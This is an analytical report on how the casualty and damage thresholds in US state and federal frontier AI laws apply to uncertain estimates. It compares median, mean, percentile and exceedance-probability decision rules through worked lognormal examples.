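# Decision rules for casualty and loss estimates that straddle a statutory threshold

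## The statutory thresholds and estimates that fall on both sides of them

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, which regulates the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI, compares the three. The laws define catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A large developer must publish a framework that sets out how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. Only a risk above the threshold is a covered risk, which the framework has to address.

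Analysts can only estimate the casualties from an incident that has not happened, and an honest estimate is a range, which may well run from a handful of people to several hundred. The laws do not specify whether a developer should compare the threshold of 50 with the middle of that range, its average, its top, or something else, and the choice often determines whether the risk counts as catastrophic.

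### The definition and where it applies

California's law, SB 53, came first. The state enacted it in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. The text, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model "will materially contribute to" one of the two harms. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.) The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

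- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes, regardless of the size of the harm, risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from another source, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

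The law counts the dead and the seriously injured in one total, here called casualties, so an attack that kills nobody but seriously injures 60 people exceeds the threshold. "More than 50" means 51 or more. The casualty and dollar thresholds are alternatives, with no provision for combining them, so an incident with 45 casualties and $900 million in damage exceeds neither. Separate incidents can't be added together either. The legislature seems to have narrowed the law on purpose here. The July 2025 version used the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing, and the final law kept only the first of those terms.

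Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original definition with California's and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. It also provides that a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property. A cyberattack that lowers the value of a company's shares by $2 billion and does $300 million of other damage therefore stays below New York's threshold.

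Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows California's definition clause by clause, including the exclusions. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later.

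In December 2026 only California's law is in force, and the other two take effect within weeks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and, like New York's law, excludes losses of equity value. It changes the list of incidents slightly by adding cyber weapons and by replacing the states' test of whether the model's assistance was expert-level with a test of whether it was publicly available. In September no AI bill had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By late November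 the sponsors had released a revised outline while committees argued over jurisdiction, according to Faisal (2026) in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Legislators have chosen different thresholds in different bills. The July 2025 version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, set it at 100 or more, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of $500 million in damage.

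### No percentile, confidence level or best estimate

SB 53 sets exact values for the computing power that makes a model a frontier model, the annual revenue that makes a developer large ($500 million), and the time a developer has to report a critical safety incident (15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury). It has no rule for handling uncertainty, and neither the definitions nor the section on frameworks mentions a probability, percentile, confidence level or best estimate. The closest it comes to a standard is the phrase "foreseeable and material", which could refer to how likely an incident is, how bad it would be, or both.

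The framework section requires large developers to define and assess "thresholds", but these are capability thresholds, which set what a model must be able to do before the developer concludes that it could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer could include a rule for uncertain casualty estimates in that part of its framework, but the section doesn't require one.

California has no obvious way to fill the gap. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but this duty does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk." New York's amended law, by contrast, lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the act, and that power appears broad enough to include a rule about estimates.

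The FRONTIER Act bill comes closest to the language of risk analysis. Under the bill, licensed outside organizations would assess whether the very largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which it defines by weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks, considering "the probability and magnitude" of each. But this test applies to the mitigation of risks that already count as catastrophic. To determine which risks count, the bill uses the same bare figures as the state laws.

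### How to describe an uncertain harm

Suppose an analyst thinks that an incident would cause 2, 8, 20, 51 or 200 casualties, and that these five outcomes are equally likely.

The median is the middle outcome, 20. The mean is the sum of the five outcomes, 281, divided by five, or about 56. The mean is much higher because the one very bad outcome, 200, raises it without changing the median. If that outcome were 2,000 instead, the mean would rise to about 416 and the median would still be 20. When outcomes are not equally likely, the mean weights each one by its probability, and the result is the expected harm.

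A percentile is a value with a given share of the probability below it, so there is a 95% chance that the harm is below the 95th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile. An uncertainty interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Unless another figure is given, intervals here are 90% intervals, which run from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The analyst allows a 5% chance that the harm exceeds the upper end, so the upper end is not a worst case.

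A straddling estimate is one whose interval begins below the threshold and ends above it. An analyst can also calculate its exceedance probability, the probability that the harm is greater than the threshold. In the five-outcome case, two of the five outcomes are above 50, so the exceedance probability is 40%.

Five outcomes are too crude for real work, so analysts use a smooth curve, in this case the lognormal distribution. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The uncertainty is then symmetric in ratios rather than differences, so a value at least ten times the median is as likely as one at most a tenth of it. A lognormal quantity is never negative, which suits a count of people, and its distribution has a long tail on the right.

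Casualty estimates can be expected to have a roughly lognormal shape because a toll is often roughly a product of several factors. For a chemical release, these are the amount released, the number of people within reach, the share of them who are exposed, and the share of those who come to serious harm. If the four factors are independent and the analyst knows each to within a factor of 3.2 either way, at 90% confidence, the 90% interval for the product is about a factor of 10 either way. Multiplying the four extremes together would give a factor of about 100, but the factors will rarely all be extreme in the same direction. Modest doubt about each input therefore yields an interval whose top is about a hundred times its bottom. The lognormal shape is an assumption, and a different distribution with the same 90% interval could have a much heavier tail.

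### An invented incident

In an invented example of this kind of incident, someone uses a frontier model's expert-level assistance to release a toxic chemical in a public building. The developer's analysts estimate casualties using a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 and a 90% interval from 2 to 200. These figures describe conditional severity, meaning how large the harm would be if the incident happened. The probability of the incident is a separate number.

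The median and the interval fix everything else. On a bell curve the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, written σ, is

σ = ln(200/20) / 1.645 = 1.40

For a lognormal distribution the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2):

mean = 20 × e^(1.40²/2) = 20 × 2.66 ≈ 53

To get the exceedance probability, find how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the median on the logarithmic scale, then look up how much of a bell curve lies beyond that point. With Φ for the share of the curve below a point,

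P(more than 50) = 1 − Φ(ln(50/20) / 1.40) = 1 − Φ(0.65) ≈ 26%

So the incident would probably stay under the threshold, with about one chance in four of going over. Is it a catastrophic risk? It depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the rule looks at | Result in the example | Covered risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle of the estimate | 20 | No |
| Mean | The expected harm | 53 | Yes, barely |
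| Upper end of the interval | The 95th percentile | 200 | Yes |
| Lower end of the interval | The 5th percentile | 2 | No |
| Exceedance probability, cut-off 50% | The chance of more than 50 casualties | 26% | No |
| Exceedance probability, cut-off 10% | The chance of more than 50 casualties | 26% | Yes |
| Precautionary default | Whether evidence rules out more than 50 | It does not | Yes |

Two developers could agree on every number in this example's estimate and still disagree about whether SB 53 covers the risk, and nothing in the statute would prove either of them wrong.

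The rules in the table fall into a few groups. One covers a risk if its exceedance probability is above a chosen cut-off, so the example, at 26%, is covered under any cut-off lower than that. Another compares the median or mean estimate with 50. A third uses the upper end of the interval if the aim is to miss no catastrophe, or the lower end if the aim is to impose duties only where the harm would almost certainly be large enough. Precautionary defaults presume that a risk is above the threshold unless the developer produces evidence that it is not.

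Dollar estimates raise the same problem. A hypothetical cyberattack with a median loss of $400 million and a 90% interval from $40 million to $4 billion has the same proportions as the chemical release. The $1 billion threshold is 2.5 times the median, just as the threshold of 50 is 2.5 times the median of 20 for the release. The probability that the loss exceeds $1 billion is again 26%, the mean is about $1.07 billion, and the decision rules disagree in the same way.

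The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose further study of the chemical release leaves the median at 20 but shrinks the interval to between 6 and 63 casualties, which halves σ to 0.70. The median rule gives the same result as before, and so does a rule based on the upper end of the interval, because 63 is still over 50. But the mean drops from 53 to about 26, and the exceedance probability drops from 26% to just under 10%. Under the mean rule, or under a 10% cut-off, the developer could now remove this risk from its framework.

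## Which quantity is compared with the threshold

The lognormal estimate for the chemical release, with its median of 20 and its interval from 2 to 200, describes conditional severity, which is the number of casualties if the release happens. Suppose the developer's analysts put the chance of a release over the next year at 1%. The unconditional distribution for that year then has 99% of its probability at zero casualties, for the case where no release happens, and the remaining 1% follows the lognormal curve.

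An analyst can apply any decision rule to either distribution, with very different results:

| Quantity | If the release happens (conditional) | Allowing for the 1% chance (unconditional) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 0 |
| Mean | 53 | 0.53 |
| 95th percentile | 200 | 0 |
| Chance of more than 50 casualties | 26% | 0.26% |

The 95th percentile changes the most. It is four times the threshold on the conditional distribution and zero on the unconditional one, because there is a 99% chance of no casualties. The unconditional distribution reaches 20 casualties only at the 99.5th percentile, and 50 at about the 99.74th. A developer that compared the unconditional 95th percentile with the threshold would ignore every incident with a probability below 5%, even one that was certain to kill a million people if it happened, so the rule is less cautious than it might seem.

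So the choice of distribution matters at least as much as the choice of rule. The frontier AI laws don't specify a distribution either, but their wording gives some evidence about which one applies.

### Three readings of the definition

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk that" a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute to" harm above the threshold in a single incident. There are at least three ways to turn this definition into a calculation.

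On the scenario reading, the developer compares each scenario's conditional severity with the threshold. For the chemical release, the developer summarizes the curve from 2 to 200 in some way and compares the result with 50. The developer also has to decide separately whether a 1% chance of a release is "foreseeable and material".

On the exceedance reading, the probability of a harm above the threshold must be material. The developer needs only the probability that a release happens and causes more than 50 casualties, which is 0.26%.

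On the expected-harm reading, the developer averages casualties over all possible outcomes, including the one where nothing happens, and compares the average with 50. For the chemical release, the average is about 0.5 casualties, a hundredth of the threshold.

The grammar favors the exceedance reading. The words after "risk that" describe an event in which a model contributes to more than 50 casualties in one incident, and the number is part of that event. Most people would take "a material risk that the river will rise more than two meters" to be about the chance of a rise above two meters, and wouldn't first work out the size of a typical flood. The exceedance reading also doesn't need a percentile, which the statute doesn't give. Any given outcome is either above 50 or not, so only the probability that counts as "material" is left undefined. The scenario reading leaves that undefined too,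 and the developer still has to choose between the median, the mean and the upper end.

The rest of the statute gives the scenario reading some support. Its framework duties treat catastrophic risks as things that a developer can list, assess and mitigate, much like the scenarios in a risk manager's list. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, in the text that AGORA archives, includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If the chemical release happened and seriously injured 12 people, the scenario reading would require the developer to report it to the state within 15 days, provided the developer had classed the release as catastrophic. The exceedance reading would require no report under this item, because the catastrophic event was a release with more than 50 casualties, which did not occur. A legislature that wanted early warning would presumably want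 the 12 injuries reported.

But the scenario reading has a serious weakness: the answer depends on where the scenario begins. Suppose the 1% comes from a 10% chance that someone attempts a release and a 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and that failed attempts hurt nobody. An analyst who starts from a successful release gets a 95th percentile of 200 casualties and a mean of 53. For one who starts from an attempt, 90% of the outcomes are zero, so the 95th percentile drops to 20 and the mean to 5.3. Under either rule, the risk goes from covered to not covered, although the two analysts agree on every fact. The probability of a release with more than 50 casualties is 0.26% in both versions.

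The expected-harm reading fits the text worst. For its expected harm to exceed 50, the chemical release would need a probability of about 94%. At a probability of 1%, it would have to average more than 5,000 casualties. An attack that had a 1% chance of happening and would certainly cause 1,000 casualties would have an expected harm of 10, so a law with a threshold of 50 would not cover it, which is hard to believe. The words "single incident" are also hard to reconcile with this reading, because thirty incidents a year with two casualties each have a combined expected harm of 60, yet none of them comes near the threshold. An average also can't materialize, and it already takes likelihood into account, so "material" would either add nothing or count likelihood a second time. The federal bill is further evidence against this reading. It has a later step for weighing the probability and magnitude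 of catastrophic risks, which would make little sense if the term had already combined them.

### "Will" in the definition and "could" in the duties

A developer that wanted the law to cover less could argue that, because the definition uses "will materially contribute" rather than "could" or "may", a harm counts only if it will probably exceed the threshold. On that reading, the chemical release would not count, because even if it happened, it would have only a 26% chance of exceeding 50.

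This reads too much into "will". A risk that it will rain tomorrow can be a 10% risk. If "will" required certainty, or even better-than-even odds, "risk" would be redundant. The FRONTIER Act uses the same construction elsewhere, where it clearly doesn't require certainty. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a framework must describe how third parties assess "the risk that such risk thresholds will be exceeded". SB 53 also has stronger language for more serious cases. Its whistleblower section, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it in September 2025, protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The legislature would have had little need for those adjectives if every catastrophic risk already had to be probable.

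People who paraphrase the definition drop or replace "will", seemingly without noticing. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm summary, uses "could cause". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act describes a risk that a model "materially contributes to" the harm. An earlier discussion draft of the federal legislation, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had no such verb and referred to a material risk "of the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". That version fits the exceedance reading even more naturally than the enacted state laws do. The July bill restored "will materially contribute", which seems to describe the model's causal role more than probability.

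The framework duties use weaker words than the definition. A large developer must describe how it identifies capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", how it mitigates "the potential for catastrophic risks", and how it uses third parties to assess that potential. Read literally, these duties also cover risks that might turn out to meet the definition.

That argument works better for "could pose" than for "potential for". SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. A later section requires the state to set up a channel for the same summaries, but refers to "any assessments of the potential for catastrophic risk". New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses both phrases in the same paragraph. The drafters apparently used them interchangeably, so it would be unwise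 to base a lower standard for mitigation on "potential for".

"Could pose", by contrast, has a practical effect when a developer tests what a model can do, usually before anyone has a casualty estimate. The developer can't yet know whether the estimate will fall below the threshold, above it or on both sides. The developer therefore can't cite a median of 20 to justify never having assessed the chemical release, because getting the median required that assessment. After the assessment, the definition still determines whether the release counts as a catastrophic risk.

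### Counting likelihood twice, or not at all

Whichever reading is right, likelihood should enter the calculation once. This is easy to get wrong, especially when one team estimates severity and another estimates likelihood.

Suppose a developer treats a risk as covered if the chance of more than 50 casualties in the next year is above 0.1%. (This cut-off is illustrative and not set by any statute.) The chemical release has a 1% chance of happening and a 26% chance of exceeding the threshold if it does, so the correct figure is 0.26%, and the risk is covered. If a reviewer then multiplies the 0.26% by the 1% chance of a release again, the result is 0.0026%, and the release is wrongly treated as not covered.

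The opposite mistake is to compare only the conditional 26% with the cut-off. That happens to give the right answer for this release, but the conditional figure doesn't depend on how likely a release is. It would still be 26% if the chance of the release were one in a million or one in a trillion.

| Chance of the release | Likelihood ignored | Likelihood counted once | Likelihood counted twice |
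|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26%, covered | 0.26%, covered | 0.0026%, not covered |
| 1 in a million | 26%, covered | 0.000026%, not covered | Practically zero, not covered |

A developer applying the scenario reading can miscount likelihood in two ways. It counts likelihood twice if it compares an unconditional figure with 50 and then also considers whether the incident is likely enough to be material. If it classifies scenarios by conditional severity and never applies the "foreseeable and material" test, it leaves likelihood out entirely.

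Even an analyst who counts likelihood only once has to choose a period and a way of grouping incidents, and the statutes specify neither. If the chance of a release stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one release with more than 50 casualties is 0.26% over one year but about 1.3% over five. Splitting an incident into narrower scenarios lowers the figure for each one. A developer could divide the chemical release into ten scenarios, one for each type of building, with a 0.1% chance each. Each would then have a 0.026% chance of exceeding the threshold, and none would meet the 0.1% cut-off, although the total risk would be unchanged.

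The definition offers some protection against this kind of slicing, at least on the exceedance reading. It refers to "a single incident" of a listed kind without tying it to a particular scenario, so the natural quantity is the chance of at least one such incident from any source. The words "a single incident" rule out adding casualties across incidents, but not adding the probabilities of the different ways one large incident could happen.

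### Official readings

No court or agency appears to have published an interpretation of the phrase as of December 2026, although informal guidance may exist. The closest published source is the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53, which describes catastrophic risks as "those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". "Would result" suggests conditional severity, which fits the scenario reading. But the same sentence omits serious injuries, and elsewhere the analysis refers to evidence that "such harms could occur". The committee's staff were writing a summary for legislators and probably were not choosing between two kinds of probability distribution.

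Earlier drafts give limited evidence of what "material" means. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of SB 53 let developers explain why they excluded models that "do not pose material catastrophic risks". The definition already required a catastrophic risk to be material, so the draft in effect applied the word twice. The final law has no such clause, so only the definition excludes immaterial risks. An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined a similar term, "critical risk", as "a foreseeable and non-trivial risk". "Non-trivial" suggests a low standard, and "material" in the enacted law may set a higher one, but neither word is defined numerically.

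Congress could delegate the problem to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, including how developers identify their risk thresholds. Those rules could specify the distribution.

### "Material" in securities law

Until then, US securities law is the obvious place to look, since it has used "material" for decades to define what companies must not mislead investors about. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when a merger that might never happen becomes material. Basic, a manufacturing company, had been meeting with Combustion Engineering since 1976 about a possible merger. It publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, then approved an offer of $46 a share in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued.

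The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain merger depends on a "balancing" of its probability and its anticipated magnitude. Being bought out is about the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so merger talks can be material at an early stage, even though most talks at that stage fail. The Court considered its approach consistent with an earlier case in which negotiations were material while the merger was "still less than probable". It rejected Basic's argument that talks are immaterial until the two sides agree in principle on price and structure, reasoning that a rule that made any single fact decisive would cover too much or too little.

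Applied to AI, this would mean that a risk could be material without being probable, and that the worse the harm, the less probable it would need to be. A developer couldn't dismiss the chemical release just because 0.26% is a small number. It would also have to consider how far above 50 the casualties might go, since a 0.26% chance of several thousand casualties is more serious than the same chance of 55. The Court pointed to board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations as evidence of probability. For a frontier model, comparable evidence might be test results showing that it gives useful help with chemical weapons, or records of users seeking that help.

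But the analogy with *Basic* has limits. The Court wrote of balancing probability and magnitude, and it endorsed an advisory committee's warning against reducing materiality to a numerical formula. NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, goes further than the opinion when it describes the test as probability "multiplied by" magnitude, which would favor the expected-harm reading. The AI laws also contain the sort of bright line that the Court refused to draw. An incident that has a 90% chance of happening, and would certainly have a toll of 45 if it did, falls outside those laws however its probability and magnitude are balanced. *Basic* can therefore help only with how likely a harm above the threshold must be. And the Court confined its ruling to mergers, expressly leaving aside other uncertain information such as earnings forecasts.

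The AI definition also doesn't specify whose decision counts. In securities law, the U.S. Supreme Court treats a fact as material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder. The AI definition applies the word to a risk and identifies no equivalent of the shareholder. The test in *Basic* fits much better with the SB 53 clause that forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". A court could apply the test there with few changes, by considering whether the misstatement would have mattered to a reasonable reader of the developer's disclosures.

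## Rules based on the probability of exceeding the threshold

Under an exceedance rule, the analyst estimates the probability of exceeding the threshold and treats the risk as covered if that probability is above a cut-off. For the chemical release, the conditional probability is 26%.

Analysts can estimate the exceedance probability by simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain factor (the amount released, the number of people within reach and so on), multiplies the values to get a toll, and repeats this thousands of times. If 2,600 of 10,000 simulated releases cause more than 50 casualties, the exceedance probability is 26%. Analysts then need a cut-off to compare this probability with. No frontier AI law sets one, but they can use decision theory to derive it from the consequences of the two mistakes a developer can make.

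### Deriving the cut-off from the costs of error

A developer can cover a risk that in fact lies below the threshold, and so pay for tests and safeguards that the law didn't require. Call the cost of this mistake c_over. It can also leave out a risk that lies above the threshold, at a cost of c_miss, which is mostly the harm that safeguards would have prevented. If p is the exceedance probability, covering the risk is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving it out is a mistake with probability p. Covering has the lower expected cost when

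(1 − p) × c_over < p × c_miss

which rearranges to

p > c_over / (c_over + c_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this cut-off for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. The cut-off depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so a developer doesn't need to put a dollar value on a casualty. It can also be right to act on the less probable possibility. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate.

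| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Cut-off | Chemical release (26%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Not covered |
| 3 times as high | 25% | Covered, barely |
| 9 times as high | 10% | Covered |
| 19 times as high | 5% | Covered |

The decision on the release changes when a miss is about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm (74% divided by 26%), so anyone who thinks a miss is at least three times as bad should cover it.

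The costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticizes the costs supplied with a widely used German loan dataset: 1 for rejecting a good customer, 5 for approving a bad one, and 0 for rejecting a bad one. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whichever kind of customer it refused, so the two costs of refusing should be equal. A developer could make the same error by counting the whole harm as the cost of a miss. Because it pays for safeguards whether or not the risk is above the threshold, the cost of a miss is the harm minus the money saved on safeguards. If safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 3 units of harm, c_miss is 2 and the cut-off is 33%. A developer that used 3 for c_miss would get a cut-off of 25%, and at probabilities between 25% and 33% it would cover a release that, by its own figures, it shouldn't.

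Weather forecasters avoid this problem with a simpler version of the formula. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) describes the cost-loss model, in which protective action costs C and prevents a loss L, and a user should act when the probability of the event is above C/L.

The loss in C/L has to match the probability that C/L is compared with. Suppose that covering the chemical release costs $1 million a year and would prevent $500 million of harm from a release that exceeded the threshold. C/L is then 0.2%, which is below the 0.26% annual probability of such a release, so the developer should cover it. If the developer uses the conditional probability of 26% instead, the loss has to be multiplied by the 1% chance of a release, which reduces it to $5 million. C/L becomes 20%, which is below 26%, so the developer should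 still cover the release. Using 26% with the full $500 million would leave out the 1% chance of a release.

No single conditional cut-off can be right for every scenario. A cut-off of 10% might suit incidents with a 1% annual chance, but it would be much too low for otherwise identical incidents that are a thousand times less likely.

The formula also overstates how wasteful a false alarm is. If a release would have injured 30 people, safeguards against it still prevent 30 injuries, even though the law didn't require those safeguards. Counting that benefit lowers c_over and therefore the cut-off.

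### Who chooses the ratio, and how good the probabilities are

In manufacturing, the company that inspects a part often chooses the decision rule. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, treat evaluating measurement uncertainty as a technical task and choosing a rule as a business decision about costs. That division works less well for catastrophic risk, because the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards while most of the harm from a missed catastrophe falls on other people. A developer that sets its own ratio of that harm to the cost of unnecessary safeguards therefore has an incentive to set it too low.

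A developer could at least publish its results for several ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on kidneys from deceased donors, does this for the decision whether to keep a kidney in the normal allocation sequence. It uses the same formula and tests seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, which give cut-offs from 91% down to 10%. Its main results assume that wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, which gives a cut-off of two-thirds. Doing the same for the chemical release would show readers that the classification changes at a ratio of 3.

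A cut-off based on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm works as intended only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the risks given a 25% chance of exceeding the threshold do exceed it. Taggart and colleagues tested this on two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They treated a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, so the best cut-off for calibrated forecasts would have been 25%. But the official forecasts scored best with a cut-off of 34% because they predicted too much heavy rain, and an automated system that predicted too little scored best at 16%. The researchers could measure these errors because they had more than 78,000 forecasts to compare with the actual rainfall. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and experts may disagree about the probability.

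### Why percentile rules are exceedance rules

A rule that compares a percentile with the threshold is an exceedance rule with a particular cut-off. For example, if the 95th percentile of an estimate is above 50, less than 95% of the probability lies at or below 50, so more than 5% lies above it. Conversely, if more than 5% of the probability lies above 50, the 95th percentile must be above 50. Testing whether the 95th percentile exceeds 50 is therefore equivalent to testing whether the probability of exceeding 50 is more than 5%, at least for a smooth distribution like the lognormal.

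More generally, comparing the q-th percentile with the threshold is equivalent to comparing the probability of exceeding the threshold with a cut-off of 100% minus q%, so the median rule has a cut-off of 50%. In a rainfall example from Taggart and colleagues, a forecaster should warn if the 75th percentile is above 100 mm or, equivalently, if the chance of more than 100 mm is above 25%. For the chemical release, the 75th percentile is about 51 casualties, just above the threshold of 50, so the 26% exceedance probability is just above a 25% cut-off.

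Together with the cost formula, this shows how each percentile rule weighs a miss against a false alarm. The median rule treats them as equally bad. A rule based on the upper end of a 90% interval treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule based on the lower end has a cut-off of 95%, which makes sense only if unnecessary safeguards are 19 times as bad as a missed catastrophe. A developer that adopts any of these rules has accepted its weighting of the two mistakes, even if it has never discussed one.

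No exceedance rule is equivalent to the mean rule, whatever its cut-off. A hypothetical attack A has a 40% chance of causing 60 casualties and otherwise causes none, so its mean is 24. Attack B has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 casualties and otherwise causes none, so its mean is 100. The mean rule covers B but not A. An exceedance rule can cover B only if its cut-off is below 1%, and it would then cover A as well.

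The difference comes from how the rules weigh errors. The cost formula assigns the same c_miss to a missed risk whether the toll is 51 or 10,000. Suppose instead that the cost of an error is proportional to the toll's distance from the threshold, at the same rate on both sides, so that missing a toll of 60 costs 10 units and covering a risk with a toll of 40 also costs 10. The expected cost of leaving the risk out minus the expected cost of covering it is then the mean toll minus 50, so covering the risk has the lower expected cost exactly when the mean is above 50. Taggart and colleagues prove a more general version that allows different rates on the two sides.

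### How far above the threshold the harm would go

An exceedance rule can rank risks badly because it treats every miss as equally serious. With a 5% cut-off, it covers an attack that has a 6% chance of causing 51 casualties but leaves out one that has a 4% chance of causing 100,000.

The statutes count tolls of 51 and 100,000 alike as catastrophic, so a rule that applies their definition has no reason to distinguish between them when classifying the harm. But the law doesn't set a threshold for the probability. If "material" depends on both probability and magnitude, as in *Basic*, a 4% chance of 100,000 casualties should count even if a 4% chance of 51 doesn't.

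Weather services solve this in practice by using several severity thresholds, each with its own probabilities. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) illustrates the method with a warning system for Sydney that has thresholds at 100, 150 and 200 mm of rain in a day. The forecaster estimates the chance of exceeding each threshold, looks up the warning level for each of the three results, and issues the highest. An AI developer could likewise keep a 5% cut-off for more than 50 casualties and add cut-offs of 1% for more than 500 and 0.1% for more than 5,000. These would cover the attack with a 4% chance of 100,000 casualties. The extra thresholds stay within the statutory definition, since any incident with more than 500 casualties also has more than 50.

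Each line has to mean "this much or more" rather than a separate band. Taggart and Wilke give the example of a forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. No band reaches the 10% needed for a warning, so the forecaster issues none, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Yet a forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse does lead to a warning. A developer that assessed "51 to 500 casualties" and "501 to 5,000 casualties" separately could miss a serious risk in the same way.

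### Combining the casualty and dollar thresholds

An incident can qualify by exceeding either the casualty threshold or the dollar threshold, so an exceedance rule should use the probability that it exceeds at least one of them. That probability can be higher than the probability of exceeding each threshold considered separately.

Suppose a cyberattack on a power grid would, if it happened, have an 8% chance of causing more than 50 casualties and a 7% chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Neither probability reaches the 10% cut-off. But if the two outcomes are independent, the attack has an 85.6% chance (92% × 93%) of staying below both thresholds and a 14.4% chance of exceeding at least one, which is high enough for the risk to be covered.

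Independence is probably the wrong assumption for most attacks, because a longer blackout harms more people and also does more damage. The more often the two outcomes occur together, the lower the combined probability:

| How the two outcomes are related | Chance of both | Chance of at least one | Covered at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0% | 15% | Yes |
| They are independent | 0.56% | 14.4% | Yes |
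| They often occur together | 5% | 10% | No, at the cut-off |
| Damage above $1 billion always comes with more than 50 casualties | 7% | 8% | No |

An analyst who simulates casualties and damage in the same run does not have to guess how the two are related. The combined probability is the share of runs in which the attack exceeds at least one threshold. Taggart and Wilke similarly define a storm warning category as hailstones of at least 20 mm, wind gusts of at least 25 meters per second, or both.

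A developer that uses percentiles can easily overlook the problem. In the grid example, the 90th percentile is below 50 for casualties and below $1 billion for damage, so two separate comparisons would leave the risk out. To use a percentile correctly, the analyst has to divide casualties by 50 and damage by $1 billion for each simulated attack, keep the larger result, and take the 90th percentile of those results across all attacks. An attack's result is above 1 exactly when the attack exceeds at least one threshold, so the 90th percentile is above 1 exactly when the combined probability is above 10%.

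### The British criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a numerical cut-off for a very similar threshold, an accident that kills 50 or more people. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) proposes that the risk of such an accident from a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical plant next to a housing estate, is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%.

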